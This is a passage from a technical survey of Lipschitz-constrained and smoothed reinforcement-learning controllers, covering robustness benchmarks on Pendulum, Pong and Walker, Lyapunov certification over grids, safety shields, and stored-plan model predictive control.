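*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) normalises the network's output by the size of its gradient and adapts the limit on the slope during training. Its successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), filters noise out of the observations and penalises the slope of the policy.

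Penalties do not guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the policy may be steep between the states where training evaluated the penalty. If the limit on the constant depends on the data, premise 2 also fails, unless the generalisation bound accounts for the choice of limit, as in structural risk minimisation.

### Three effects to measure

Experiments with smooth policies can test three different effects.

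- *Smoother actions.* The action changes less from one step to the next, which reduces wear on motors.
- *Robustness to perturbed observations.* The controller still works when its sensor readings are noisy, late or deliberately altered.
- *Performance on unseen states.* The controller does nearly as well in new states as in its training states.

A Lipschitz bound directly limits the effect of a sensor error, since an error of size e changes the action by at most L_π·e. The generalisation guarantees concern performance on unseen states, which good results on the other two measures do not establish.

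### Pendulums and Pong

Barbara and colleagues first trained policies to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and the other. An unconstrained network learned these jumps and scored −153. A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 smoothed them and did almost as well, scoring −157.

The two policies differed much more under disturbances. The Lipschitz policy could keep the pendulum upright with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, and also when an attacker altered the observations by up to 0.11, but the unconstrained policy could not in either case. Robustness increased steadily as the bound decreased, until the bound reached 3, which was too tight for good control.

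They then compared all four designs on the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The network gives each paddle move a score, and the bound limits how fast these scores can change as the image changes. The table shows averages over four training runs, and its last two columns give the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose.

| Design | Bound | Steepest slope found | Game score | Random noise | Targeted attack |
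|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

The Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 10 played almost as well as the unconstrained one and withstood targeted attacks more than ten times as large. The spectrally normalised policy with a bound of 20 lost nearly every point.

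Smoothness alone can't explain why the spectrally normalised policies played badly. The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 had a similar measured slope (6.90, compared with 6.05 for spectral normalisation) and won easily. Barbara and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation leaves only very smooth policies, none of which plays well. It may instead exclude the smooth policies that play well, or make them hard to find, since the spectrally normalised networks also trained very slowly.

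### Smooth over time or smooth in every direction

A policy can produce smooth actions and still be sensitive to noise. The cart's states cluster near the line v = −p. On that line, the policies −2p − 3v and p − 11(p + v) both apply a force of p newtons, so an undisturbed cart near it moves almost identically under either policy. But a velocity reading that is off by 0.1 metres per second changes the force by 0.3 newtons under the first policy and by 1.1 newtons under the second.

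Researchers have usually combined a penalty on differences between consecutive actions with a penalty on differences between the actions in a state and in a perturbed copy of it. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the first penalty is often enough. Suppose two states can lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn, Lee and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the actions of two such states is at most twice the average penalty.

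This effect depends on how much the possible next states overlap. If the dynamics and policy are deterministic and no two states ever lead to the same next state, the result gives no information about neighbouring states. Random exploration during training usually creates some overlap. The result also concerns an average over visited states, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

CATS uses only the penalty on consecutive actions and increases its weight steadily during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to become smooth. CATS was tested on five simulated tasks with two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC. The smoothness score measures how much rapid oscillation the actions contain, so lower is better. CATS reduced it by 63% on average compared with unregularised training.

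The table shows results for Walker, a two-legged robot that has to walk forwards. "Noisy return" is the return when each sensor reading contains a random error of up to half its usual standard deviation.

| Training | Method | Smoothness score | Return | Noisy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1.68 | 3,510 | 1,652 |
| PPO | CAPS | 0.51 | 3,626 | 2,398 |
| PPO | LipsNet++ | 0.99 | 2,344 | 2,109 |
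| PPO | CATS | 0.41 | 4,071 | 2,427 |
| SAC | none | 1.27 | 4,189 | 2,902 |
| SAC | CAPS | 1.18 | 4,651 | 3,082 |
| SAC | LipsNet++ | 1.09 | 4,419 | 3,692 |
| SAC | CATS | 0.42 | 4,714 | 3,583 |

With PPO, LipsNet++ lost only a tenth of its return under noise, but its return without noise was already much lower. Similarly, noise had little effect on the imitated vehicle with a very tight Lipschitz limit, but that vehicle performed poorly even without noise. With SAC, LipsNet++ had the highest average return at this noise level. The ranking of the smoothing methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the noisy returns are wide, often several hundred points either way.

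In a further test on Walker and the one-legged robot Hopper, Ahn and colleagues strengthened the penalties until the actions were very smooth. The penalty on consecutive actions then preserved much more of the return than the penalty on perturbed states or the slope penalty in LipsNet++. They argue that this is because limiting the slope in every direction also blocks changes in action that the task requires. A single global Lipschitz constant has the same drawback.

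### Smoothing the critic

*POISE* (2026) changes the *critic* rather than the policy. The critic is the network that estimates the value of each action and guides the policy's training. Suppose that near the best action, the critic's estimate falls by about b/2 times the squared distance from that action. If moving to the next state changes the slope of the estimate with respect to the action by u, the best action moves by u/b. Keeping the old action would then give an estimated value about u²/(2b) below the new best.

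With u = 1, the best action moves by 0.1 under a sharply curved critic (b = 10), and keeping the old action loses 0.05 in value. Under a flatter critic (b = 1), the best action moves by 1 and the loss is 0.5. POISE penalises this loss, whereas an earlier method, PAVE, penalised changes in slope and low curvature separately.

On six simulated tasks, POISE reduced the smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. The return rose by 14% on one task and fell by 11% on another, with no clear change on the other four. POISE gives no Lipschitz bound for the policy. It assumes that the best action changes smoothly with the state, which fails where two distant actions have nearly equal value.

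Some evidence also comes from real machines. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies LipsNet's gradient normalisation to a four-legged robot and reports smoother movement and more accurate speed control. Song and colleagues used LipsNet++ to drive a small vehicle.

### Little evidence about unseen states

These experiments mainly test for smoother actions and robustness to perturbed observations. Barbara and colleagues started their pendulums in random states, and Ahn and colleagues evaluated policies with new random seeds. The test states were therefore new but came from the same task settings as the training states. The published comparisons are between different policies, not between each policy's training and test returns.

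Wang and colleagues did measure that difference in their temperature experiment, and much smoother policies had only a slightly smaller gap. A stricter test would exclude part of the state space from training, such as all states in which the cart moves quickly to the left, and compare how policies with different Lipschitz bounds perform there.

### Certification on a grid

Once a controller has been trained, a Lipschitz bound can also support a guarantee that holds in every state of a compact set. We check a condition at finitely many points, require it to hold with some margin, and use the Lipschitz constant to extend it to the states in between.

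The condition often involves a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step, the system approaches the target. For the cart under the controller −2p − 3v, V = |2p + v| + |p + v| works, because away from the limits each step reduces it by at least a tenth.

The certificate takes four steps.

1. Define the decrease in a state s as D(s) = V(s) − V(f_π(s)), where f_π(s) is the next state under the controller.
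2. Find an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of D. If V has constant L_V and the closed loop has constant K, then L_V(1 + K) is enough.
3. Choose a margin m and a grid such that every state lies within m/L of a grid point.
4. Check that D is greater than m at every grid point. Between grid points D can fall by at most m, so it is positive everywhere.

Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors used this approach in an early example from 2017, with a statistical model of the dynamics learned from data.

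With L = 5 and m = 0.05, the grid radius is 0.01, so covering a unit cube in the maximum norm takes 50 points per axis. The table assumes a computer that checks a million points per second.

| State variables | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| 6 | 16 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.7 million years |

A loose bound on the network makes the check take much longer. If the available bound on D is 50 instead of 5 for the same controller, a check over six state variables needs a million times as many points and takes about 500 years instead of 4.3 hours.

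The margin also has to shrink to zero near the target, because V cannot decrease by more than its own value. A grid check therefore has to leave out a small region around the target, and that region needs a separate argument.

The grid needs far fewer points if its spacing adapts to the margin. If we measure distance by the same formula as V, then D has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.9 for the cart. Since D is at least 0.1V, checking a point with value V certifies all states within a radius of 0.05V. Certifying all states with V between 0.1 and 1 takes about 40,000 points on a uniform grid, but only about 1,800 if the spacing grows with V.

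The Lyapunov function can be a neural network too. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound and subtracts from each network's output its value at the target, so the resulting function is zero there and has the same Lipschitz constant.

### Checking random states

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, combine a learned Lyapunov function with a *shield*, a filter that corrects unsafe actions. A standard controller for robot arms proposes the joint torques, and a learned policy adds small corrections. For a given state, the condition that V falls fast enough has the form b·τ ≤ c, where τ is the list of torques and b and c depend on the state. If the proposed torques violate this condition, the shield replaces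 them with the nearest ones that satisfy it:

τ − b(b·τ − c)/|b|².

When b is zero, the torques have no influence on V, so the shield can't make V fall fast enough if it isn't already doing so. When b is close to zero, the correction can become very large. The shield is therefore switched off when |b| is too small. As a result, the shielded controller may be very steep, or even jump, although the networks inside it are Lipschitz.

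The shield also relies on a learned model of the dynamics. If the model's error is at most δ, the condition needs an extra margin of L_V·δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. With a cautious estimate of 600 for L_V, even an error of 0.001 requires an extra margin of 0.6.

In simulations of a two-joint arm, the method reduced tracking error by 41% under normal friction and 24% under strong friction. Most of the improvement came from the learned Lyapunov function.

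Cirrincione and Fagiolini also give the bound with an error of order N^(−1/(d+2)) that appeared earlier in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control*. The violation at a state is the amount by which V falls short of its required rate of decrease, or zero if V meets it. They check N random states and claim that the largest violation anywhere in the compact set is at most the average violation in the sample plus this error.

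That claim is false because Hoeffding's inequality compares a sample average with an expected value, not with the value at a particular point. Suppose the violation is zero in 99% of the set and rises to 0.5 in the rest. The average violation is then at most 0.005, and the error term vanishes with enough samples, so the bound would limit the largest violation to 0.005 when it is actually 0.5.

The argument works if it uses the largest sampled violation instead of the average. If every state lies within r of a sampled state, the largest violation anywhere is at most the largest sampled one plus L·r. For N uniformly random states in a d-dimensional cube, r is typically of order (log N / N)^(1/d). For large N this shrinks faster than the published rate, but it is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. With ten state variables, a grid with three points per axis has 59,049 points and a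 radius of 0.17, so a Lipschitz constant of 5 requires a margin of 0.83. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call their own rate vacuous above ten dimensions, and their study of a seven-joint arm has 35 dimensions.

### Reusing stored plans

*Data-Driven MPC with Adaptively Sampled Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Pan, Castellano and Mallada, 2026) uses a covering to guarantee performance rather than stability. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a computer plans several steps ahead, applies the first action, and then plans again. This can be too slow for fast machines, so Pan and colleagues compute plans in advance and store them.

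In a new state x, their controller finds the stored state x_i that minimises J_i + λ·d(x, x_i), where J_i is the planned cost from x_i, λ is a fixed weight and d is the distance between the two states. It then applies the action stored for x_i. The policy jumps wherever the selected state changes to one with a different action. The Lipschitz assumptions apply to the dynamics, the cost of each step and the planned total cost, but not to the policy.

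Let J be the lowest possible cost from a state. The guarantee is that the controller's cost exceeds J by at most μ(J + η), where μ is the chosen tolerance and η is a small constant that keeps the requirement reasonable when J is near zero. It holds if every state lies within

(μ(J_i + η) − (1/δ − 1)J_i) / (λ/δ + (1 + μ)L_J)

of some stored state x_i. Here L_J is the Lipschitz constant of the planned cost, and δ is a number below 1 that approaches 1 as the plans get longer. Longer plans therefore allow a coarser covering.

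The proof also requires γL_x < 1, where L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. As γL_x approaches 1, the required λ grows without limit and the allowed radius shrinks to zero. The cart does not meet this condition in its original metric, where γL_x is 1.089 at γ = 0.99.

Their algorithm starts with large cells, computes a plan from the centre of each, and splits every cell that is too large for the guarantee into three along each axis. They tested it on a simulated rocket landing with six state variables, γ = 0.8, μ = 1.2 and η = 3. These tolerances allow a cost of up to 2.2J + 3.6. With 15-step plans, the algorithm needed 531,441 stored trajectories, or nine cells along each axis. With 20-step plans it needed 354,537, and 27-step plans did not reduce the number further. In 50 test landings, the relative error was far below the permitted 1.2, so the covering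 condition was much stricter than these landings required.

### One controller or a whole class

Certifying a trained controller requires an upper bound on that controller's Lipschitz constant, which we can compute after training, whereas uniform convergence requires a limit that applies to every policy the learner might have chosen. Certification therefore often takes far fewer evaluations. For six state variables, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, a grid check needs five points per axis, or 15,625 in total. The sharper covering bound for the whole class of 1-Lipschitz policies required 55 million samples.

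The grid check covers every state in the compact set, however rarely it occurs, while uniform convergence bounds only average performance under the training distribution. But the grid check requires a condition that we can evaluate at any chosen point, which usually means a model of the dynamics with a known error, and we must repeat the check whenever the controller changes. Uniform convergence needs only recorded data.

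Neither method is necessary if only the average performance of one finished controller matters. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to a fresh test sample because the controller was fixed before the data were collected.

Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant is also not enough to guarantee generalisation in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces for Partial Differential Equation Control* shows how limiting a network's weights makes it Lipschitz, but treats the covering number as only one part of an error bound. Exploration and convergence cause further errors, and according to the paper, no known bound for deep reinforcement learning included them in 2018.
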